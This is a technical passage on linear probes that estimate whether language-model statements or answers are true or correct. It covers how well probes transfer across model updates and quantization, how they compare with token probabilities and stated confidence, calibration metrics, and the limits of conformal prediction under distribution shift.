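The statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false regardless of the model, so a researcher can run an old set of labelled statements through a new model and train a new truth probe on its activations.

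Grades of one model's answers may be wrong for another model's answers. Suppose an old model answers 60 percent of a set of questions correctly and a new model answers 85 percent correctly. The new model is right on 95 percent of the questions the old one got right and 70 percent of those it got wrong. The old grades are then correct for the new model on only 69 percent of the questions. A probe trained on the new model's activations with the old grades could be perfectly calibrated for predicting whether the old model answers correctly. Its average score would then be 0.60, while the new model's accuracy is 0.85, so its ECE on the new model's answers would be at least 0.25.

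A probe can use one model's activations to predict whether another model will answer correctly, as long as the grades are for the second model's answers. In *Masked by Consensus*, such probes ranked about as well on full test sets as probes on the answering model's own activations in mathematics, and for two of three models on factual questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise compares predictors that needed no training and reports no systematic advantage for models that predict their own correctness. Presumably many questions are hard for both models. This shared difficulty helps with ranking, but a probe can't use it to determine how often a particular model succeeds.

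Whether a book cited in an answer exists doesn't depend on which model reads the answer, so a label on the text can be reused to train a probe for another model. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on text that Llama-3.1-8B had written, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of the AUROC of a probe trained on Mistral's own text.

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. It can change which answers a model gets right, but it doesn't change which statements are true. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, trained new truth probes on a 16-bit and a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, using the same statements. In both versions, accuracy on unseen topics levelled off near 100 percent in the upper layers. They also asked different versions to judge negated statements in words. The 16-bit model was right 93 percent of the time, two 4-bit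 versions 92 and 93 percent, and one 2-bit version only 49 percent. The statements' truth labels apply to all of these versions, but grades for the 16-bit model's answers would be wrong for at least 44 percent of the 2-bit model's answers.

A new probe also needs its own penalty and its own correction. Settings that work on one model can overfit badly on another, even with identical labels. When Rathmayr and colleagues used all the activations with the default penalty, the test AUROC was 0.851 on the smallest reader and between 0.786 and 0.810 on the three wider ones. On the widest reader, the probe fitted its training data almost perfectly.

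### Leaving the old probe in place

Fine-tuning and quantization start from the existing weights, so the activations keep roughly the same layout and an old probe still gives sensible scores. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how well old probes still rank examples after these changes, using probes that detect harmful requests, private data and similar content, not truth. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9 percent of 840 tests on quantized models. After fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, it fell by at least that much in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private data were affected most. Retraining the probes on the changed models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC, so the activations still contained most of the information, but the direction encoding it had changed.

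A mismatch in numerical precision can still reduce performance. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran a reader at a different precision from the one used in training, and its AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16.

Truth probes have transferred well between versions of a model in at least one test. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied difference-of-means probes from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to its instruction-tuned version. On six topics, their accuracy was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of fresh probes. The scores can't have moved far enough to put many statements on the wrong side of the cut-off, but these probes did not output probabilities, so the test did not measure calibration. Results for other kinds of truth may be less stable across versions. When Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary statements and tested them on sycophantic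 lying, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

A probe can rank examples about as well after a model is updated, even if its scores change. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to versions fine-tuned on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC changed by at most 0.011. This is partly because, if rotation by an angle θ is the only change, a probe keeps cos θ of the separation between the classes, which is 87 percent at 30 degrees. The probes kept 88 to 98 percent.

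Tsatsos also tested the probes on harmless requests that sound alarming. At a cut-off of 0.5, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 percent of these requests on the base models and 38 to 68 percent on the new versions. The AUROC for telling these requests from toxic ones changed by no more than 0.042, so the toxic requests' scores probably rose as well. The wrong flags increased because the activations had moved along the probe's direction and the old constant no longer fitted. The base rate did not change, since the requests and labels were the same throughout.

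*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring truth probes' scores before and after a model is changed. The researchers trained probes on 1,600 simple true and false statements, then fine-tuned the models on tens of thousands of invented documents about a fictional AI company. They used the unchanged probes to score statements about whether various things exist, including real things (such as penicillin), things from famous fiction and things the researchers had made up.

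| | Qwen3-14B, before | After | Llama-3.3-70B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of real things minus made-up things | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| AUROC, real against made-up and fictional | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Both the gap and the ranking got worse on Qwen, while on Llama the gap shrank by more than half but the ranking barely changed. When the comparison was limited to made-up things, the AUROC on the fine-tuned Llama was 0.89. If the logits in each class are roughly normal, calibrated scores with that AUROC would differ by about 0.46 on average between the classes, so the observed gap of 0.11 is much too small. The scores are probably too close together, and Platt scaling on new labels could spread them out again.

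Qwen's result is harder to interpret because fine-tuning changed the model's outputs as well as the probe's fit. In sentence completions about made-up things, the average probability the model assigned to "real" rose from about 6 percent to about 60 percent after fine-tuning. Its activations may contain less information about what exists, and only a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model's activations could show how much less.

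Nutter and colleagues recognize that fine-tuning may shift a probe's calibration. They checked for this by measuring the probe's AUROC on unrelated statements, such as ones about cities and translations. AUROC mostly stayed high, but it can't detect a shift in calibration.

A new system prompt can also affect a probe, without changing the model's weights. On the unmodified Qwen model, the same probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on bare statements and 0.966 to 0.978 in chat format, depending on the system prompt. (The probes seem to have been trained on these bare statements, which would inflate the first figure.) *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that instructions also change which direction a probe learns. Without an instruction, a probe trained on one arithmetic task transferred only weakly to factual statements, but it reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the model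 was instructed to assess truth.

None of these studies reports the ECE of a truth or correctness probe before and after a model update. The most useful measurement would be the probe's calibration intercept and slope on the same labelled statements in both versions, compared with those of a newly trained probe. Even without labels, a user can compare the probe's average score on a fixed set of statements across the two versions. The share of true statements in the set doesn't change, so if the average moves from 0.50 to 0.60, the probe must be miscalibrated on at least one version.

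Duan's repair also needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both versions, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where a case counted as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC. A good map should also restore the old constant and spread. But a map fitted by ordinary regression will miss some of the variation in the activations, so the scores may end up too close together.

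A correctness probe needs graded answers from the new version of the model, because restoring the old scores is the wrong goal. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to answer questions it used to get wrong, and even a perfect map would return the probability that the old version would have answered them correctly.

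## Probes compared with token probabilities and stated confidence

A probe needs access to the model's activations, labelled answers to train on, and refitting when the model changes. The model's output also contains measures of confidence, most of which need no training, so a probe is only worth the trouble if its scores are better than theirs. Researchers usually compare probes with four of them:

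- Token probability is the probability the model gave its answer while writing it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.71 here.
- P(True) comes from a second prompt, which shows the model the question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability of "(A)".
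- Agreement is the share of other sampled answers to the same question that match the first one.
- Verbalized confidence is the number the model writes when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right.

Token probability and agreement among a model's answers don't directly measure the chance that an answer is right. A right answer can have a low token probability because the model must split its probability between different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington" for the first US president. Agreement measures how strongly a model favours an answer, which may be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but never above 0.6. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement (0.89) and the lowest correlation (0.20).

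### Giving every score the same labels

A probe learns the base rate and the spread of its scores from labelled answers. Token probabilities and stated confidence are often used without labels, so comparing raw ECEs favours the probe even if the activations contain no extra information about correctness. A fair test would recalibrate every score on the same labelled answers, for example with isotonic regression, and then compare the recalibrated scores on new answers. Recalibration hardly changes AUROC, but the probe still has an advantage because its direction was learned from labels.

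*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) shows the size of this effect. It reports results for nine reasoning models on mathematics and question answering, averaged over 36 combinations of model and dataset.

| Score | What it needs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Nothing extra | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
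| Verbalized confidence | A second response | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability, corrected using agreement | Two answers to each of 400 other questions | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Correctness probe with isotonic regression | 400 graded answers | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Agreement | 100 more answers to every test question | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

The correction in the third row uses no correctness labels. It matches token probability to how often two sampled answers to the same question agree, and it removed about two thirds of the ECE. This reduces the probe's calibration advantage over token probability from 0.146 to 0.018, while its AUROC advantage stays at about 0.08. With 600 test answers in 12 bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.045, so the probe had almost no room to improve on calibration. Agreement between sampled answers ranked answers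 best by a wide margin, but it requires 100 extra responses per question, more than most users can practically generate.

Sarfati and colleagues compared their forecasting probe with the forecasting model's stated confidence. The probe and stated confidence were about equally good at ranking forecasts, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70 percent of the time, and those with a stated confidence of 0.75 were right only 44 percent of the time. Sarfati and colleagues did not recalibrate the stated confidence for this comparison, and isotonic regression on a few hundred graded forecasts might have removed most of the difference in ECE.

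On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also ranked responses better than stated confidence did, by 0.110 in AUROC after responses that stated a probability mid-reasoning were removed. No rescaling of the stated confidence could close this gap.

### Comparisons in 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied the probabilities that language models assign to answers. The models had up to 52 billion parameters, and most were pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. When a prompt listed the options by letter, so that each answer was a single token, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. It became much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because the models chose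 that option too rarely.

Training a model on human feedback made its probabilities look badly miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. So the same temperature worked across tasks, at least for that model.

P(True) was harder to calibrate. Without examples, it was usually close to 0.5 for the model's own answers. Adding examples to the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC, much as rescaling a probe's outputs would. Like probes, few-shot P(True) needs labelled data, since the examples include labels.

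Kadavath and colleagues also trained an extra output, called P(IK) for "I know", to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, so a question with 20 right answers appeared in the training data 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, which adjusted far more parameters than training a linear probe does. P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows how the 52-billion-parameter version did on other tasks.

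| Test data | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained version was better at ranking arithmetic questions than trivia questions, but the scale of its scores did not carry over, and its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the version trained on all four tasks (the first four rows). On story completion, the trivia-trained version gave nearly every question a low score, and its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. Scores on unfamiliar tasks were mostly too low. On school mathematics, which was new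 to both versions, training on all four tasks improved calibration but made the scores too high instead.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared linear probes with the outputs of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They trained the probes on each of three question sets and tested them on held-out questions from the same set. The probes were more accurate than the outputs in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points. The probes were also well calibrated, whereas GPT-J's output probabilities were reasonably calibrated on science questions and poorly calibrated on the other two sets.

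Other researchers had compared disagreements between a probe and the model's output to lying, since the activations seemed to contain the right answer while the output was wrong. Liu and colleagues found few cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, except on CREAK, a set of true and false claims. In most disagreements, either the probe or the output had low confidence. Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' success to better calibration on uncertain answers.

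They also recognized that only the probes had been trained on labels. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on labelled answers, its outputs were more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on the third dataset. Without fine-tuning, the largest gap between outputs and probe was on CREAK, where GPT-J's outputs were 50.4 percent accurate and the probe was 71.0 percent accurate. The outputs could still have ranked true claims above false ones fairly well, with accuracy near chance because the cut-off was badly placed.

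Users now mostly ask post-trained models questions without including examples in the prompt. Many models also reason at length before they answer, so the probability of the whole response depends largely on tokens that have little to do with the answer. Researchers have begun to check where the cut-off lies before they conclude that a probe detects information missing from the output.

### A model that always answers yes

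Villuri, Shaik and Doboli made this check in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave models the premises of 600 logical arguments, once with the valid conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit. The models had to answer YES or NO when asked whether the conclusion followed. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50 percent. Changing the order of the options in the prompt made no difference.

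A linear probe on the same model's activations had an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8 percent. The 600 arguments shared 30 logical structures, and each test used a structure absent from the probe's training data. Most of the information was also in the model's output, so it was not hidden knowledge. The margin, the YES logit minus the NO logit, had an AUROC of 0.887 with no training. Its mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero and it was positive on every trial, so the model's top choice was always YES.

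Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single new cut-off for the margin on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth. Over all 30 structures, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Setting the cut-off at the median margin, which requires only knowing that half the conclusions are valid, worked equally well. Adding four worked examples to the prompt gave 81.4 percent accuracy by moving the average margin almost exactly to zero, while the AUROC barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.893).

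| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's answers were less accurate than the mid-sized model's mainly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. This did not affect the largest model's margin.

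The fitted cut-off improves accuracy but not calibration. It was 2.93 on the logit scale, so the smallest model typically gave YES a probability of about 0.95 relative to NO, although only half the conclusions were valid. Treated as probabilities of validity, these scores have an ECE of roughly 0.44. Subtracting 2.93 from every margin centres the scores but leaves them too close together. If the margins are roughly normal in each class, a typical valid conclusion would then score about 0.60, while about 81 percent of conclusions with that score would be valid. Correcting this would require multiplying the centred logits by about 3.5, which Platt scaling could do. Platt scaling did no better than the single cut-off in accuracy, but accuracy doesn't depend on the spread of the scores.

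The study implies that a probe has to outperform the margin, not just the model's answers, to support a claim of hidden knowledge. Anyone who can see the token probabilities can compute the margin, so the information in it isn't hidden. By this standard, hidden knowledge added 0.076 to AUROC on the smallest model and 0.008 on the largest. Even these figures may overstate it, because the probe had labels and the margin didn't. Some of the probe's success also came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe without the premises still reached an AUROC of 0.817.

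The output sometimes lacks information that a probe can read from the activations. In a second task, the prompt described two or three moves of an ant on a grid and stated a final position, and the smallest model had to judge whether that position was right. Wrong positions looked as plausible as right ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.704, compared with only 0.587 for the margin. When the prompt used arbitrary letters in place of YES and NO, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, an almost perfectly reversed ranking that no choice of cut-off could correct.

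The cut-off is also sensitive to wording. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a cut-off on one phrasing of the question and applied it to another, accuracy was 77 to 83 percent if the two phrasings had similar average margins, and 63 to 75 percent if the averages differed by two standard deviations. A small change in the prompt can therefore require recalibrating the cut-off, even though the signal needs no training.

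### Stated confidence and correctness in the activations

A model might state its confidence inaccurately even though its activations contain good information about correctness. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but fails to use it.

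The cosine alone doesn't establish that conclusion. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, and such vectors can still give strongly correlated scores, as with the truth probes that Ying and colleagues compared. Miao and Ungar also compared ten-dimensional subspaces and found them about as far apart as random ones, but the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same questions would be more direct evidence. They call the accuracy information well calibrated because it has a correlation of 0.80 with observed accuracy, but correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration.

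They also compared the direction separating average activations for high and low stated confidence with the direction separating those for high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the cosine between the two directions was as high as 0.26. When it asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, at a different layer. They attribute this to reasoning interfering with the confidence signal. But the combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The written solution therefore can't have caused the change, though being asked to solve the problem may have contributed.

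Their repair corrects a probe's score with isotonic regression, then adds a vector to the activations that pushes the model towards stating the corrected score as its confidence. On mathematics problems, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The ECE of token probability was 0.68 or higher. This isn't a fair comparison of the signals, because the repaired confidence used labels and the others did not. A user who only needs a probability could read the corrected probe score directly. The vectors also moved stated confidence up and down on other datasets, but the calibration results cover only mathematics.

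### Ranking after a shift

A measure that needs no training has no training set for the test data to differ from. Campos and colleagues compared a probe with the probability the model assigns to its own yes/no verdict on whether a program works. The table gives each one's AUROC for predicting whether the verdict is right.

| Test data | Qwen3-Coder, probe | Qwen3-Coder, verdict probability | gpt-oss, probe | gpt-oss, verdict probability |
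|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same programming language | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| New programming language | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| From contest problems to library tasks | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| From library tasks to contest problems | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

When the probes were tested on a new language, their scores fell by about 0.1 but stayed above those of the verdict probability. On a new benchmark, the probes ranked at about chance, and the verdict probability did better every time, although it was never very good. When predicting whether the program itself works, the probe on gpt-oss fell from 0.86 to 0.69 in a new language, which matched the score for the probability of "yes".

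A similar reversal occurs in text. In ProbeDrift, sequence probability beat the shifted probes on short answers but was no better than chance on long ones. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compared an untrained score based on attention with several trained detectors, holding out each dataset in turn. Detectors that read hidden states did about as well as the untrained score on familiar tasks and substantially worse on held-out ones. (That comparison also concerns ranking.)

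But probes sometimes outperform token probabilities under shift. Sarfati and colleagues trained correctness probes on ordinary mathematics problems and tested them on harder competition problems. On Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for token probability. Stated confidence can deteriorate too. On their Al Jazeera questions, it ranked forecasts only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.587. Probes seem safest when only the difficulty or language of a task changes, but this pattern is loose because ProbeDrift includes failures between datasets for the same task.

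### Calibration after a shift

Zollo and colleagues also measured ECE when the fitting data differed from the test data. They tested shifts between groups of languages on the same kind of mathematics problem, between two mathematics datasets, and among three question-answering datasets.

| Score | New languages | New mathematics dataset | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
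| Verbalized confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Token probability, corrected using agreement | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Probe trained on agreement | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The probe in the table learned to predict whether a second sampled answer would match the first, and isotonic regression then corrected its scores. It had the lowest ECE of the measures that need only one response at test time, though its lead over raw token probability on mathematics was negligible. The comparison doesn't include the probe trained on correctness labels.

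Correcting token probability improved its calibration on new languages and new question-answering datasets but worsened it on a new mathematics dataset. The relation between token probability and agreement must have differed between the two mathematics sets, so the correction fitted to the old set was wrong for the new one. Uncorrected token probability was also miscalibrated, with ECEs ranging from 0.101 to 0.290. In the same study, the ECEs of token probability and verbalized confidence rose sharply as the models' accuracy fell, as expected if scores stay high on hard questions.

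On competition mathematics, whether the probe has the lowest calibration error depends on how the model was trained. For the ordinary Qwen3-8B, Sarfati and colleagues report an ECE of 0.083 for the probe and 0.270 for the best alternative, token probability after isotonic regression. On a version they trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe still ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probability, the next best.

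A score's ECE can fall in a new language even as the score gets worse at separating true statements from false ones. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested P(True) on the same true and false statements in eight languages. They computed it as the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". From English to Thai, the ECE fell from 0.236 to 0.163, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.744 to 0.628. The Brier scores were 0.266 in English and 0.274 in Thai, both worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. The calibration part of a Brier score is at least the square of the ECE, so apart from sampling error, perfect recalibration would lower the English Brier score to 0.211 or less, while the Thai one might stay as high as 0.247. The English scores were therefore much more worth recalibrating, despite their higher ECE.

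### Combining scores or switching between them

Probes and outputs make partly different mistakes, which is a reason to use both. Liu and colleagues averaged the probe's probability with the output's, using a weight chosen on 500 validation questions. The average beat the probe alone in four of six cases. The gain was largest on science questions, where GPT-J's accuracy rose from 88.6 to 90.5 percent. In the two cases where averaging helped on other question sets, the gain was at most 0.3 points. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) combines activations with token entropy and a measure of how activations vary inside the model. The combination detected errors better than activations alone, and the measure of variation was important for maintaining performance on new datasets.

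An average of two calibrated scores may not be calibrated. Suppose the base rate is 50 percent and a probe and a token probability both give an answer 0.8. If they reflect independent evidence, the odds multiply to 16 to 1 and the right score is 0.94. If they reflect the same evidence, the right score is still 0.8. The average is 0.8 either way. A logistic regression on the two logits can learn from labels how much the evidence overlaps by fitting only two weights and a constant.

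Those weights may be wrong after a shift. A regression fitted on familiar programs would give the probe most of the weight, because the probe ranked verdicts much better than the verdict probability did. It would keep that weighting on a new benchmark, where the probe's ranking was no better than chance. Fitting the weights on several datasets, holding out each in turn, would show whether a combination is robust and would penalize a probe that only works on familiar data.

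Another option is to use the probe on familiar material and token probability elsewhere. This requires a way to recognize unfamiliar material, and it can make the ranking of answers worse if the two scores have different scales. For example, an answer with a stated confidence of 0.93 would rank above one with a calibrated probe score of 0.75, even if answers with that stated confidence are right only 70 percent of the time. Both scores therefore need correcting before a system switches between them.

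Testing the scores on a small labelled sample from the new source is a more direct way to choose between them. With 100 labels, half of them positive, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05. A sample of that size is large enough to detect that a probe has dropped to 0.48, but too small to distinguish 0.67 from 0.64. The user can also use the same labels to set the constant for the chosen score.

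## Conformal prediction and the exchangeability assumption

Platt scaling and similar corrections use held-out labels to turn a probe's score into a better probability. Conformal prediction uses them to turn the score into a set of labels that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90 percent, called the coverage. The coverage guarantee holds for any probe, however badly scaled, as long as the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but it fails if the calibration cases are trivia questions and the new case is a mathematics problem.

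### From scores to sets of labels

Split conformal prediction is the usual version. For a truth probe, it needs n labelled statements that the probe has not trained on and an allowed error rate α:

1. For each calibration statement, subtract the score of its correct label from 1. A true statement that scores 0.8 gets 0.2, and a false one with the same score gets 0.8. This number is the statement's nonconformity.
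2. Sort the n numbers and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. For a new statement, compute the nonconformity of "true" and of "false", and output every label at or below the cut-off.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value. If the new statement is exchangeable with the other 99 and there are no ties, the nonconformity of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent probability of being among the lowest 90, which is exactly when the output contains the correct label. With fewer than nine calibration statements, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list, so the procedure must always output both labels.

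The output can be "true", "false", both or neither. The table shows two probes with different cut-offs.

| Score | Output with a cut-off of 0.70 | Output with a cut-off of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | true | true |
| 0.50 | true, false | (empty) |
| 0.10 | false | false |

A prediction set contains one label when the other conforms too poorly to include, and both labels when the score is too weak to exclude either at the chosen error rate. An empty set always counts as a miss. Empty sets occur when the probe is right on more than 90 percent of the calibration statements, because the procedure can then reach 90 percent coverage without labelling doubtful cases. With one shared cut-off, the same probe can't produce both empty sets and two-label sets.

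### What 90 percent coverage leaves open

The 90 percent coverage is an average over new statements and possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration statements, coverage on later statements usually lies between 83 and 95 percent, depending on the calibration set. Its standard deviation across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points.

Coverage also doesn't indicate whether the scores are calibrated. For example, temperature scaling changes the scores but not the order of the nonconformity values, so conformal prediction outputs the same sets before and after scaling.

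The guarantee also does not apply within each subject. If 80 percent of the statements are about cities and 20 percent are about medicines, coverage can be 90 percent overall with 95 percent on cities and 70 percent on medicines.

Conformal prediction with 90 percent coverage does not guarantee that 90 percent of the answers marked correct are correct. Suppose a correctness probe gives only two scores, and 100 of the 1,000 answers in the calibration set are correct.

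| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 50 | right |
| 0.1 | 40 | 850 | wrong |

The cut-off is the 901st smallest nonconformity, which is 0.2. The outputs contain the correct label for 910 of the 1,000 answers, so coverage is 91 percent. But only 60 of the 110 answers marked right (55 percent) are right. Two-label sets can cause the same problem, because they always contain the correct label. If 60 percent of outputs contain both labels, all the errors fall in the other 40 percent, and a quarter of those can be wrong at 90 percent coverage.

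*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines selection-conditional coverage, a guarantee that applies only to the cases a rule has selected. A user would need this guarantee here, but ordinary split conformal prediction doesn't provide it.

### Probes that decide only when confident

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) uses linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the prompt to predict which answer the model will give after reasoning. If the probe is confident enough, the system returns the prediction and skips the reasoning. A prediction counts as right if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong, so these are neither truth probes nor correctness probes.

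The method is called conformal, but its rule differs from the procedure above. The rule is to find the lowest cut-off at which at least 90 percent of the validation predictions above it match the model's answers. This targets accuracy among confident predictions, which is the right quantity for the purpose, but the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to it. If ten validation predictions pass a cut-off and such predictions are right 70 percent of the time in the long run, at least nine of the ten will still match about 15 percent of the time. Trying many cut-offs makes a lucky result more likely.

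On 27 text classification datasets, the system reduced inference costs by 65 percent on average. Accuracy rose slightly on average, and the largest drop was 1.4 percentage points. In a separate test, probes predicted whether the model's output would follow a required JSON format. Their confident predictions were as little as 84 percent accurate, which was below the target even without a deliberate distribution shift.

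For multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Ashok and May also held out one dataset at a time and trained and calibrated the probes on the task's other datasets. On average, the savings were 81 percent and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. These averages cover fewer datasets than the first ones, so they aren't directly comparable, but a cut-off that had become too lenient would produce this pattern. The loss in accuracy also understates the probes' errors, because they tend to mispredict the model's answer on questions that the model gets wrong anyway, where a misprediction often doesn't lower accuracy.

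Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, but accuracy was near chance. They suggest that a linear probe can't detect errors that the model doesn't represent internally. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, however, ranked answers accurately before the model had written them, so Ashok and May's result may be specific to their questions and setup.

### A third class for statements the model can't know

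Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a "neither" class to truth probes. They generated names for nonexistent cities, medicines and other things, and used them in statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago." No model can have learned whether such a statement is true. They then trained three linear probes, each separating one class from the other two, and combined their outputs into probabilities that add up to 1.

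The nonconformity of a label is (1 − (p − p′))/2, where p is the label's probability and p′ is the highest probability among the other labels. Prediction sets are built with α = 0.1 and calibration sets of 1,327 to 1,628 statements, and the probe abstains unless the prediction set contains exactly one label. Abstaining is different from answering "neither", which predicts that the activations resemble those for invented names.

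Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a conformal layer to ordinary two-class probes, calibrated it on true and false statements, and counted every empty or two-label prediction set as "neither". The probes labelled many statements about invented things true or false. If the probes detected truth itself, these statements should have fallen outside the confident regions for both labels. They conclude that the probes rely on spurious cues.

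This failure is partly due to the geometry of the method. A two-class linear probe has only one logit, and a conformal layer with a single cut-off can withhold a label only when that logit is near the boundary. A statement with an extreme logit always gets exactly one label, however unfamiliar it is, so the layer can't detect unfamiliar statements. The guarantee also never covered the statements with invented names, because they weren't exchangeable with the calibration statements.

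The three-class probe outperformed the two-class probes across 16 models and three datasets. It also transferred better to datasets it had not trained on, where the two-class probes did poorly. The comparison uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures classification performance, so it does not test coverage or calibration after the shift. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names may not represent real gaps in a model's knowledge, such as obscure towns. Statements that fall in those gaps would also not be exchangeable with the calibration data.

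### How much coverage a shift can cost

The earlier example of three kinds of shift used logits with a variance of 2, centred on 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. With a large calibration set from that population, the 90 percent cut-off is 0.69, so the output includes "true" for scores of at least 0.31 and "false" for scores of at most 0.69. If half the statements are true, keeping this cut-off after each shift gives the following coverage.

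| Change | True statements | False statements | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All logits rise by 1.5 | 99% | 59% | 79% |
| Classes are 40% as far apart | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Same distance, but reversed | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on the loss that holds for any kind of shift. They allow each calibration case i to have a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance:

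lost coverage ≤ Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

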